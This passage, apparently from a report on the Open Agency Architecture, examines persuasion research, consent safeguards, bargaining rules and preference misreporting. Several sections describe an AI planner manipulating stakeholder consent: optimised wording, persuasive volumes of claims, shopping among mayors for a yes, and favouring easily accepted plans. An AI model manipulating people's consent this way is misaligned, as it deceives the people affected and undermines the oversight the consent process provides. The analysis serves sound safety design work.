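At least 15% of all the patients, or 20% of those who said yes, agreed only because of the wording. The share of those who said yes could be as high as 53%, because some people might have agreed after the neutral version and refused after the optimised one, in which case more of the others must have moved from no to yes. As with the drug trials, no experiment can identify which patients agreed only because of the wording.

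*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measures how persuasive current AI is in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either an AI or a human persuader, and nobody told them which. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for cash prizes.

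The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points on average, compared with a control conversation on a non-political topic. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Some debaters then used a coaching tool to practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments, but they still lost. The researchers also tried limiting the AI to roughly the message length and speed of a human debater.

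| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI did about as well as a coached debater. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to how much information it could deliver. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This correlation doesn't prove that more claims caused more persuasion, but the restriction also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned.

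Participants could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with feeling that the other party had lied (0.05), and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. This is a serious problem for the condition that people know the risks, because a patient may sincerely report feeling well informed after hearing many false claims.

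The fourth experiment is closer to consent because people gave something up. After a conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The stakes in these experiments were low, the participants had volunteered for paid studies, and they were dealing with a stranger, so the results don't show that an AI could talk people into unwanted surgery. The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments after 5 to 10 months, the AI's average effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The follow-up to the fourth experiment found no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

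The fading also creates a problem for consent, because an agreement can last longer than the opinion behind it. A resident might rate a proposed tunnel under her house at 40 out of 100 and be willing to sign at 50. A conversation with an average effect raises her rating to 52.9, and she signs. By the follow-up, her rating has fallen back to 41.9, but the tunnel has already been built.

### Making the request safer

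A safeguard that follows naturally from the OAA's design is to treat the request for consent as an action in its own right. Let *m* be the message the system wants to use and *m*₀ a neutral explanation that the stakeholders have approved. The specification could require

max over *P* ∈ *K* of [ *P*(yes | *m*) − *P*(yes | *m*₀) ] ≤ η,

where η is a small permitted increase in agreement. With η at 0.02, the hospital's optimised explanation would fail, since it raises agreement by 0.15.

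To prove this in advance, the verifier would need a sound model of how people respond to words, which nobody has. Trying both messages on volunteers could provide an estimate, but only for people like them. The rule would also penalise good teaching, such as a clear explanation that persuades a patient to accept an anaesthetic he had refused because of a false rumour. Testing patients on the risks before they sign would help to distinguish teaching from manipulation, and would be more reliable than asking whether they feel informed.

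A simpler approach is to remove the incentive to obtain consent. The part of the system that asks stakeholders for consent could receive the same reward whether they agree or refuse, and have no contact with the planner. OAA already separates the services that elicit preferences from the ones that plan. But the planner would still choose which plans to propose, and if its objective depended on agreement, it could favour plans that stakeholders are more likely to accept over better ones.

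Checking every claim for accuracy would remove lies, but a system could still sway a patient with many true statements that all favor the same choice. In the experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Labelling the speaker as an AI may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive. Limiting the system's speed and the length of its messages does help, but only reduces its persuasiveness to that of a coached champion debater.

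For irreversible boundary crossings, the best protection may be to ask for consent twice, several months apart. The decay in the experiments suggests that much of any agreement produced by a single conversation would be gone by then. The system would have to avoid contact with stakeholders in between, because Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. An epidemic would not allow this delay. In that case, a human could ask for consent using a text that the stakeholders approved, which would also comply with Dalrymple's suggested ban on communication by superhuman systems.

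### Ten refusals in a million

A surgeon needs the consent of one person, but most plans the OAA was designed for would affect many people at once. Suppose a plan adds a protective compound to the drinking water of a million people, and ten of them refuse. The simplest solution is to exempt them, perhaps by delivering untreated water to their homes. If the compound were in the air, the plan could not exempt anyone.

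Requiring unanimity would then stop the plan, along with nearly every other plan on that scale. If each of the million people independently has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing, the probability that they all agree is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000.

The owner of a veto can also demand money for giving it up. If the plan is worth £50 to each resident, or £50 million in total, and each of the ten demands £6 million to agree, the plan costs more than it is worth and everybody loses. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed analysed this hold-out problem in a 1972 article on property rules and liability rules. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it without the owner's agreement if they pay an amount set by a court or other public body. A liability rule avoids the hold-out problem, and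 it may be acceptable for dust on a windowsill. For a substance that enters people's bodies, it would allow a refusal to be ignored for a fee. The ten may also have religious or medical objections that no payment would overcome, and an outsider can't tell a sincere objector from somebody waiting for a better offer.

Accepting a majority's consent avoids the deadlock but weakens the protection.

| Rule for a million people | Refusals needed to stop the plan | Most people it could affect against their will |
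|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | 1 | 0 |
| 99% must agree | 10,001 | 10,000 |
| More than half must agree | 500,000 | 499,999 |

No single row suits every plan. A majority might reasonably accept construction noise on everyone's behalf, while a permanent change to people's bodies should require each person's own agreement. The stakeholders would have to sort boundary crossings by severity, as they would for risk tolerances, and a planner would have an incentive to place a borderline plan in the milder class.

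Agreement is much quicker to obtain through a representative, but it covers only what the representative has authority over. The mayor of a town can allow an AI to dig up a municipal road or read the council's records, which are inside the town's boundary as an institution, but can't consent to an injection on a resident's behalf. A factory that would release fumes over the town crosses both the town's boundary and the residents' bodily boundaries, so the mayor could consent to the use of the site but not to the residents' exposure to the fumes.

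Relying on representatives also means a persuasive system has fewer people to win over. If a planner needs one host town and each mayor has a 5% chance of giving in to its arguments, approaching 50 mayors gives it a 92% chance that at least one will agree. The specification would have to limit the search for a town as well as each conversation, for instance by recording every refusal and giving later towns the reasons for it.

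The stakeholders' final vote in the OAA must not count as consent on behalf of everyone affected. If it did, a majority could waive the prohibitions, and holding the vote after the safety check would no longer protect anyone.

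## Bargaining as the source of the positive objective

In the 2022 design, a bargaining solver chooses a plan before stakeholders vote on it. The prohibitions are not enough to determine the choice, because many very different plans satisfy them, including plenty that achieve nothing.

The solver works with utilities, which are numbers that measure how much each stakeholder wants the result of each policy. These numbers are assumed for now to be measured correctly. The Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto frontier, and a bargaining solution picks a point on it, which may be a lottery between two policies. In a 2022 post, Dalrymple suggests drawing the lottery with drand, a public service in which independent organisations jointly generate random numbers that anyone can check and no single organisation can rig.

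The post does not specify a bargaining solution. Kolly and Segerie don't either, although they write in their roadmap that the mechanism should be "a bit like the S-process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to combine several advisers' valuations into one set of grants. In August 2023, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple chose the Nash bargaining solution, measured from an unusual starting point called the random dictator policy. But his programme's October 2024 call listed "quantitative bargaining solutions" among its open problems, so he had not settled the matter. ARIA funded six teams under that call, with backgrounds from economics to practical philosophy.

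### Three rules and one example

A bargaining problem consists of the combinations of utilities that the parties could reach together and the disagreement point, which is the utility each party gets if they fail to agree. A bargaining solution is a rule that assigns one outcome to each such problem.

Suppose stakeholders A and B must decide how a large engineering programme will spend its effort. A mainly wants power stations and B mainly wants flood defences. If they fail to agree, each gets a utility of 2.

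| Policy | A | B | Gains over (2, 2) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, mostly power stations | 11 | 4 | 9 and 2 | 18 |
| P2, an even split | 6 | 6 | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| P3, mostly flood defences | 3 | 7 | 1 and 5 | 5 |

The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, so it selects P1. If lotteries are allowed, it can do better. With probability *p* of P1 and 1 − *p* of P2, the product of the expected gains is

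(4 + 5*p*) × (4 − 2*p*),

which peaks at 19.6 when *p* is 0.6. A then expects 9 and B expects 4.8. At that point, raising A's gain by 1% would cost B about 1% of its own gain, so no further shift is worth making in proportional terms.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is based on the most each party could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point, which here is 9 for A and 5 for B. It gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum and makes that fraction as large as possible. The result is a 37% chance of P1 and a 63% chance of P2, which gives each party about 65% of its maximum. The egalitarian solution makes the gains themselves equal and as large as possible, so it selects P2 with certainty.

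In 1950 John Nash proved that his rule is the only one with four properties. It is Pareto efficient, it treats parties in identical positions identically, it does not depend on the units in which each party's utility is measured, and its choice stays the same when an option it did not choose is removed. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last property with monotonicity: if a party's prospects improve at every level of the other's utility, and the other's maximum stays the same, the party should not end up with less. The egalitarian rule, which Kalai analyzed in 1977, has both monotonicity and the property it replaced, but it depends on the units of utility.

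| Property | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one party's units has no effect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing an unchosen option has no effect | Yes | No | Yes |
| Better prospects never hurt a party | No | Yes | Yes |

Each "No" causes a problem in the example. If P3 disappears, the most B could gain falls from 5 to 4, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky chance of P1 rises from 37% to 53%, even though the rule gave P3 no chance of being chosen. Stakeholders would therefore have a reason to pad the list with options that nobody expects to choose. Under the Nash rule, B can end up worse off when one of its options improves. If B gets 4.2 from P1 instead of 4, the chance of P1 rises to 71%, and B's expected utility falls from 4.8 to 4.72. Under the egalitarian rule, multiplying all of B's utilities by four doesn't change what B wants, but it moves the outcome from a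 certain P2 to a 92% chance of P1. B therefore has a reason to report its utilities in the largest units that others will accept, because larger units make its gains look smaller.

Dalrymple's 2022 design requires a Pareto-optimal result, which also counts in favour of the Nash rule. The egalitarian rule can reject a gain to one party that would take nothing from the others, because it would make the gains unequal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can give a result that isn't Pareto-optimal when there are three or more parties. The Nash rule avoids both problems and extends to any number of parties by multiplying all their gains together. The perverse result for B is a defect, but probably a smaller one than depending on units that nobody knows how to set.

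All three rules also need a reasonably complete frontier. Reinforcement learning finds P2 only if it weights B's utility between 2.5 and 3 times as heavily as A's. A search that tried weights of 1, 2 and 4 would find P1 and P3 but miss P2. The loss here is small because a lottery between P1 and P3 comes close to the best result, but the number of weightings to try grows very quickly as the number of stakeholders rises into the dozens. The 2024 call asked for ways to explore the frontier and reach the bargaining solution "in a reasonable number of iterations".

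### Moving the disagreement point

If B's position without a deal improves from 2 to 3, perhaps because it has found another builder for its flood defences, P2 wins. The three policies are as good as before, but the Nash products are now 9 for P1, 12 for P2 and 4 for P3. With lotteries, the chance of P1 falls from 60% to 35%, B's expected utility rises from 4.8 to 5.3, and A's falls from 9 to 7.75.

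Whoever defines the disagreement point therefore makes much of the decision. The 2022 post does not define one, but its review stage reports on "the status-quo trajectory of the world". This presumably means where the world is heading, including a race to build powerful AI, because the parties do not have the option of keeping the world as it is today. The 2024 thesis uses doing nothing as the baseline for harm. For a system that nobody has deployed yet, that baseline is much the same, since the system would sit idle while everybody else carried on.

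Dalrymple's 2023 proposal starts instead from the random dictator policy, in which a lottery picks one stakeholder to decide for everyone. The stakeholders' expected utilities under this policy form the disagreement point for a Nash bargain.

A commenter objected that this would give fanatics enormous power. Some people sincerely believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and a powerful AI could carry that out very effectively. Suppose, for illustration, that one stakeholder in a thousand is such a fanatic, and that everyone else values an ordinary outcome at 100 and torture at −1,000,000. Everyone else's expected utility from the random dictator is then about −900, so they would accept an appalling deal to avoid the lottery.

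Replying as davidad, Dalrymple said that the dictator would only choose among improvements for everyone over a world with "no superintelligence". This rules out torture, since it would leave the heretics worse off than in that world. The commenter replied that the set of improvements might then be empty. Suppose Gregg and Jeff each regard an AI that fails to punish heretics as an abomination, and each counts different people as heretics, so that everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Two such people among billions would be enough to empty the set, because any AI that helps anybody would make Gregg or Jeff worse off.

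The objection works only if nothing could compensate Gregg and Jeff. If they would accept the AI in return for enough of something else they want, improvements exist again, though they might demand a lot. The objection is serious for a bargain that includes every human being. It is less serious for a coalition of governments, because governments regularly trade with others they consider wicked.

To apply the clarified proposal to A and B, suppose that without any superintelligence A would have 4 and B would have 5, which both prefer to the race. As dictator, A would choose an even lottery between P1 and P2, worth 8.5 to A and 5 to B, because that is the most A can get without leaving B below 5. B would choose a lottery between P2 and P3 worth 4 to A and 6.67 to B. Choosing the dictator by a fair coin flip gives expected values of 6.25 for A and 5.83 for B, which become the disagreement point.

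| Disagreement point | Utilities (A, B) | Chance of P1, otherwise P2 | Result (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2, 2 | 60% | 9, 4.8 |
| Race in which B does better | 2, 3 | 35% | 7.75, 5.3 |
| No superintelligence | 4, 5 | 5% | 6.25, 5.9 |
| Random dictator | 6.25, 5.83 | 7% | 6.33, 5.87 |

In the last row, the bargain adds less than 0.1 to either party's utility. The coin flip and the limits on the dictators already provide nearly all of the utility, and the Nash rule only removes the remaining waste.

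These baselines also serve different purposes. A world without superintelligence is a standard of fairness, and Dalrymple offered his proposal as an answer to the moral problem of finding a plan as close as possible to a fair improvement for all citizens. But a stakeholder that leaves the talks returns to the race, not to that world. B might rightly complain that P1 leaves it with 4 when it would have had 5 in a world without superintelligence, but still sign because the race would leave it with 2.

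If policies are short-lived, the parties need a new disagreement point each time one expires. If the draw produces P1 and P1 continues by default until the parties agree on something else, the new disagreement point is 11 for A and 4 for B. Neither P2 nor P3 is better for A than P1, so P1 stays in force week after week. To avoid this, the parties would have to let each policy lapse before bargaining over the next, or agree at the outset on a disagreement point for every later round.

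### Threats

B gains from a worse fallback for A as well as from a better one for itself. Suppose B prepares a trade embargo that would begin if the talks failed and would lower A's payoff by 2 units and B's by half a unit. The disagreement point moves to 0 for A and 1.5 for B, and the chance of P1 falls from 60% to 52.5%. B's expected utility rises from 4.8 to 4.95, even though the embargo never starts.

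Nash dealt with this in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where the parties first commit to what they will do if bargaining fails and then bargain from the disagreement point those threats create. He assumed that something forces them to carry out their threats, since otherwise nobody would believe a threat that also hurts the party making it. In the example, a threat benefits B if it hurts A more than 2.5 times as much as it hurts B, and a threat benefits A if it hurts B more than 0.4 times as much as it hurts A. The thresholds differ because A gains 5 units along the frontier for every 2 that B gives up.

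A can answer with an embargo of its own, which would lower A's payoff by 2 and B's by 1. With both threats in place, the disagreement point is −2 for A and 0.5 for B, and the chance of P1 is 57.5%, almost the same as before the threats. But a breakdown in the talks would now be far worse for both.

The arithmetic is simpler when two parties can transfer utility to each other one for one. Each then gets half the total plus half the difference between its own threat payoff and the other's, so each chooses its threat to make that difference as favourable as possible. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes many-party games of this kind, in which the parties split into two coalitions and each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. A stakeholder's share then depends partly on how much damage it can do, which is a poor basis for deciding what a powerful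 AI should work on.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* constructs strategies that cap the losses from failed bargaining, and shows that, under certain conditions, self-interested agents have reason to adopt them without coordinating first. The cap rules out outcomes that are worse for every party than any efficient outcome. In the example, every efficient policy gives A at least 3 and B at least 4, so both the original disagreement point and the one with embargoes are ruled out. "Open-source" means that the bargainers can inspect one another's decision procedures, which software agents could perhaps arrange but governments will find much harder.

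The OAA could instead fix the disagreement point in a way that threats cannot influence. The coalition might use a forecast of the world made before anyone announced the negotiations, though a government that expected the talks could do its damage before the forecast was made. The no-superintelligence baseline is more robust because it excludes what the parties would do to one another in a race. But it also excludes the leader's advantage in that race, and the leader has the least reason to join.

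### Adding up utilities, and voting

A planner could skip the bargain and choose the policy with the highest total utility. The totals are 15 for P1, 12 for P2 and 10 for P3, whatever the disagreement point, so threats have no effect. But the totals depend on the units used for each party's utility. If B's numbers are multiplied by four, the totals become 27, 30 and 31, and the planner chooses P3 instead of P1. Parties therefore gain by exaggerating how much they care. Maximizing the total can also leave a party worse off than it would be with no agreement. A policy that gave A 20 and B 0 would be chosen over all three, even though B would do better to leave.

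A common fix is to rescale each party's utilities so that its worst option counts as 0 and its best as 1. The totals are then 1 for P1, 1.04 for P2 and 1 for P3, so P2 narrowly wins. But if a useless fourth policy worth 5 to A and 0 to B is added, B's scale stretches to include it. This shrinks the gap between P1 and P2 on that scale, and P1 wins by 1.57 to 1.23. Anyone able to add a terrible option to the list could therefore change the result.

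Bargaining resembles summing, because the Nash lottery in the original example also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with each unit of B's utility counted 2.5 times. P1 and P2 both total 21 with that weight, so a lottery between them is acceptable. The Nash rule derives the weight from the parties' gains, so nobody has to compare how much a power station matters to A with how much a sea wall matters to B.

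Voting requires neither utilities nor a disagreement point, but it doesn't account for how strongly stakeholders prefer one policy to another. Suppose a third stakeholder, C, is almost indifferent, with utilities of 5.1 for P1, 5 for P2 and 2 if there is no deal. A and C outvote B in favour of P1. If B's disagreement utility is 3, the Nash rule selects P2, with a Nash product of 36 against 27.9 for P1, because B's gain from a deal would be two-thirds smaller under P1.

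Dalrymple's design uses both methods. The solver makes a proposal, and a weighted majority decides whether it is ready to deploy. If the disagreement point is the status-quo trajectory and the utilities are right, the Nash bargain gives every stakeholder at least what it would get otherwise, so nobody should vote no. A no vote is therefore evidence that the world-model or somebody's utilities are wrong, or that a stakeholder did not mean what it told the elicitors.

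Lotteries complicate this. If one policy is worth 10 to A and 1 to B, another is worth 1 to A and 10 to B, and the disagreement point is 3 each, then both would accept an even lottery, which is worth 5.5 to each. But the 2022 post puts the draw before the vote, so one party would be voting on a policy worth only 1 to it and would prefer no deal. If that party holds most of the votes, it will reject the result. If a rejection leads to another draw, the majority can keep rejecting until its favourite comes up. To prevent this, the stakeholders would have to vote on the lottery before the draw and bind themselves to the result, although that would weaken the vote as a last check on the policy they deploy.

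### Why anyone would join

Dalrymple's main political argument for bargaining appears in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation. He argued that decision-makers are more likely to join a coalition than to race if they can see how the coalition's results will be governed "in a way that is better for everyone than the status quo". He added that this holds only if decision-makers believe that even the winner of the race faces a real chance of existential catastrophe. He was more optimistic than some that many of the people who matter already believed this.

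Suppose a leader has a 60% chance of winning the race and a follower has 40%. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe, which happens with probability *c*, leaves both with nothing. The race is then worth 60(1 − *c*) to the leader and 40(1 − *c*) to the follower. If a safe joint project were worth 100 in total and they could divide it freely, the Nash rule would give each party its value from the race plus half of what cooperation saves. At *c* = 0.3, the race is worth 42 to the leader and 28 to the follower, and the deal is worth 57 and 43. At *c* = 0, cooperation saves nothing, so neither party has a reason to sign.

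The choice of disagreement point also affects whether the leader joins. If the coalition ignored the race and divided the benefits equally, the leader would get 50 and would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. Using the race as the disagreement point keeps a leader with a lower estimate in the coalition, but only by giving it a larger share for being ahead.

The safe path also has to offer enough value for players to choose it. The 2024 thesis models this choice as a game in which the goal is a cooperative Nash equilibrium, a state where no player gains by defecting alone (a separate idea from the Nash bargaining solution). Dalrymple argued that, under "some plausible modelling assumptions", such an equilibrium could exist if the safe path took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value during that time. Giving up as much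 as 95% of the interim value makes sense only for players who care a good deal about what comes afterwards and take the danger of racing seriously.

Expected gains can also be illusory. Dalrymple wanted the solver to accept different world-models from different stakeholders, so each party would judge a plan by its own forecast. Suppose a plan gives A 10 units if the next decade is wet and B 10 units if it is dry, with nothing for the other party. A thinks a wet decade is 80% likely, and B thinks a dry one is 80% likely. Each expects 8 units from the plan, so both prefer it to a guaranteed 5 each, although one of them will end up with nothing. His 2023 list may guard against this by also requiring plans to be improvements "from a depersonalized well-being perspective", but he does not explain there whose forecasts that perspective would use.

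The hardest party to recruit may be a leader who accepts the whole argument but doubts the project. Dalrymple put the chance that the OAA would work in time at about 30%. If a failed project simply returned everyone to the race unchanged, the leader should still join at *c* = 0.3, because a 30% chance of 57 and a 70% chance of 42 is worth 46.5, more than the 42 it would get by racing now. But Kolly and Segerie expected the major laboratories to stop building larger models for at least a year. If that pause cut the leader's chance of winning a later race from 60% to 50%, the later race would be worth 35 to it. Joining would then be worth 41.6, slightly less than racing now.

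## Who bargains, and how their preferences are found out

The bargains calculated so far assumed that the parties had already been chosen and that the solver knew what each wanted. Kolly and Segerie leave both matters open, asking who the stakeholders would be, who would represent them, how much weight each would have, and how to evaluate what each would gain or lose. Their candidates include countries, religions, companies and people from the future. In the annex to their explanation, Dalrymple concedes that the proposal must include "something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders", and suggests citizens' assemblies or elected representatives.

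### Seats at the table

Governments are the obvious first members because they can sign agreements and they control the territory where data centres stand, so a coalition without the leading AI powers could not end a race between them. But the bargain guarantees a gain only to each member, and a government may neglect some of the people it represents. Suppose a plan gives 80% of a country's people 3 units of utility each and takes 5 units from each of the other 20%. The average gain is 1.4 units, so a government that reports the average will accept the plan.

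A citizens' assembly, whose organisers pick members by lot and give them time to hear evidence, would include some of the people a government overlooks. It can still miss small groups. In an assembly of 150, a minority that makes up 1% of the population has a 22% chance of having no member. Referendums and online consultations reach far more people but in less depth, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. An assembly also can't make a state keep a promise. One workable division is for the assembly to decide what the country wants and for the government to sign, provided the government has to submit the assembly's answer unaltered.

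*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2024) argues that democratic processes are particularly valuable for AI decisions that affect whole societies. It cites Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. In both, members of the public advised a company that made the final decision, whereas stakeholders in the OAA would have a formal share in the decision.

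People not yet born would need a trustee to bargain for them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, and in 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to take part in planning as if they were living in 2060. A trustee in a formal bargain would face a harder problem, because who exists in 2100 depends partly on which plan the coalition chooses. Many future people would never exist under the disagreement point, so they have no baseline utility to compare their gains with. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Instead of comparing individual gains, the trustee could report on general conditions in 2100, such as the climate and the resources left.

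Giving future people equal weight could also let their trustee dominate the bargain. If 100 billion people live over the next thousand years and each counts as much as one of today's 8 billion, the trustee holds 93% of the weight, and no future person can correct a false report of their preferences. It would be safer to protect future people mainly through the prohibitions and to give their trustee a modest weight.

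### Weights and split seats

The ordinary Nash rule gives every seat equal weight, which rewards a group for splitting up. In the earlier example, the rule selects A's favourite policy, P1, with 60% probability and the compromise, P2, otherwise. If B splits into two states with identical preferences, the product the rule maximises includes B's gain twice.

| Seats and weights | Chance of P1, otherwise P2 | A's utility | B's utility |
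|---|---|---|---|
| One seat each | 60% | 9 | 4.8 |
| B splits into two full seats | 13% | 6.67 | 5.73 |
| B splits into two half-weight seats | 60% | 9 | 4.8 |
| A has nine times B's weight | 100% | 11 | 4 |

The economist John Harsanyi described the same effect in reverse. Under the Nash rule, parties can lose by merging into one bargaining unit. He called this the joint-bargaining paradox.

The third row removes the advantage by using weights as exponents, so that the solver maximises

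(A's gain)^*w*ₐ × (B's gain)^*w*ᵦ.

The weights need their own justification. Weighting by population, weighting every group equally and maximising the welfare of the worst-off "encode different normative priorities", according to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Even a party with a tiny weight keeps some protection. In the last row, B still gets more than the 2 it would have without a deal, because a gain of zero for B would make the whole product zero. The weights decide only how the parties share the gains above the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is the race to build AI, it already favours powerful states, and weights based on power would favour them again.

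### Measuring gains and losses

The standard way to measure how much a party wants something is to offer it gambles, a method John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. A mediator could ask A to choose between P2 for certain and a gamble that yields either P1 or no deal. With the utilities in the example, A switches to the gamble once the chance of P1 exceeds 44%, so its gain from P2 is 44% of its gain from P1. The Nash rule needs only these ratios between each party's own gains.

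Few people can state the exact chance at which they would switch, so Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) use yes-or-no questions in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*. Their algorithm proposes a mixture of options, such as two versions of an AI system that each handle a share of requests, and stakeholders accept or reject it. In one example, each of three options falls below at least one stakeholder's minimum standard, but a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% satisfies all three stakeholders.

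To map one stakeholder's limits, the algorithm first offers each option alone. It then takes one rejected and one accepted option and repeatedly halves the range of mixtures between them to find where the answer changes. Ten questions locate that point to within a thousandth. With five options, the algorithm needs four such points, or about 45 questions in all. To reduce the number of questions, it maps a stakeholder's limits only when that stakeholder rejects the current proposal. But Choo and colleagues prove that the number of questions any always-correct method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

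Yes-or-no answers can also give too little information for a Nash bargain. A and B both prefer all three policies to no deal, so each would answer yes every time, and their answers would not show which policy either of them likes best.

When no mixture satisfies everyone, somebody has to decide whose standard to breach and by how much. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot with two versions.

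| Share of conversations sent to the cautious version | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 75% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 55% | 0.46% | 9.6% |
| 0% | 0.9% | 3% |

A safety team that allows at most 0.5% harmful replies and a customer who allows at most 10% refusals can agree to send 55% of conversations to the cautious version. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, at least 75% of conversations must go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows only about 58%. The customer alone rejects both the 75% mixture and the fully cautious one, so counting objections doesn't distinguish between them, even though the first exceeds the customer's limit by two percentage points and the second by five.

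Teh and Goldberg measure each violation by its distance from the nearest mixture on the stakeholder's limit. If the aim is to keep the largest violation small, two-thirds of the chatbot's conversations should go to the cautious version. That mixture gives 0.37% harmful replies and 11% refusals. The measure makes violations comparable by convention. A mixture equally far beyond two stakeholders' limits counts as equally bad for both, even if one worries about deaths and the other about inconvenience.

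Their method aims at a small typical violation instead of unanimous acceptance, so it can use a random sample of stakeholders. Under certain conditions, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on how many stakeholders there are.

### The incentive to misreport

Under the Nash rule, B gains nothing by inflating all its numbers, but it can gain by lying about one policy. For example, B could understate the value of P1, which is really worth 4 to it.

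| B's claimed utility from P1 | Chance of P1, otherwise P2 | A's true utility | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 60% | 9 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 27% | 7.33 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 10% | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 6 | 6 |

In their classic paper *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining* (1979), Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved that when two parties divide a single good under the Nash rule, each does best by claiming to value every extra unit equally, whatever the other party reports. The same is true under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. For example, suppose two regions share £90 million. One values every extra pound equally, while the other's utility is the square root of its share, *x*, so each extra pound matters less to it than the last. The Nash rule maximises √*x* × (90 − *x*) and gives the second region £30 million. If that region claims to value every pound equally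 too, it gets £45 million.

When both regions make the claim, they split the money evenly and waste nothing, but lies about complex plans can leave everyone worse off. If B claims that P1 is worth 3 and A claims that P2 is worth 4 instead of 6, the compromise no longer looks efficient. The solver chooses a 56% chance of P1 and a 44% chance of P3, which is actually worth 7.5 to A and 5.31 to B. A lottery with a 30% chance of P1 and a 70% chance of P2 would have given A the same 7.5 and B slightly more, 5.4.

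Verification can't detect misreported preferences. Proofs can establish that a plan obeys the prohibitions and that the solver maximised the product of the reported gains, but they remain valid even if the reports are false. An auditor could compare B's claims with its past choices, but nobody has offered B a plan to change the whole world before, so there may be no relevant choices to examine. The final vote is also a weak check, because a stakeholder whose lie succeeded has no reason to vote against the result.

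Some rules give people no reason to lie about their preferences. In a pure random dictatorship, a person's report matters only if they are drawn, so they gain nothing by naming anything but their true favourite. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, when people rank three or more options, this is the only rule that never rewards lying and never selects an option that everyone likes less than another available one.

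Dalrymple's version loses this property, because his dictators are not allowed to leave anyone worse off than in a world without superintelligence. If B claims that it would have 5.5 in that world instead of 5, the most A could get as dictator falls from 8.5 to 7.25. For a single number, such as a risk tolerance, the coalition could use the median answer, which nobody can pull towards their own position by exaggerating, but no equally simple method works for whole plans.

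### Asking many people at once

Developers already combine people's preferences when they train language models on human ratings. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observes that the usual method assumes the ratings reflect a shared human intuition that statistics can recover. The method therefore treats real disagreement as noise. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to turn different people's preferences into a collective decision.

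Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule based only on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. His theorem doesn't apply to the Nash rule, which uses the strength of preferences as well as their order, but the parties can lie about how strong their preferences are.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports the best-known trial of AI as a mediator, though the language model it used is now several generations old. More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in experiments with the system, called the "Habermas Machine". People in small groups wrote down their views on a political question, and the system drafted several possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule used those predictions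 to choose one. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

Generative social choice adds a guarantee for minorities. The method, first published by Sara Fish and colleagues in 2023, uses a language model to predict how strongly a person would agree with a statement and to write a statement for a given group. It then chooses a short list of statements so that any sufficiently large group that shares a view gets a statement close to it. With 100 people and five statements, a group of 20 is large enough. In a trial on abortion policy, 84 of 100 US residents said the five statements represented them excellently or exceptionally well. The guarantee depends on the model's predictions, and in 2025 Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia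 extended it to models that predict only approximately.

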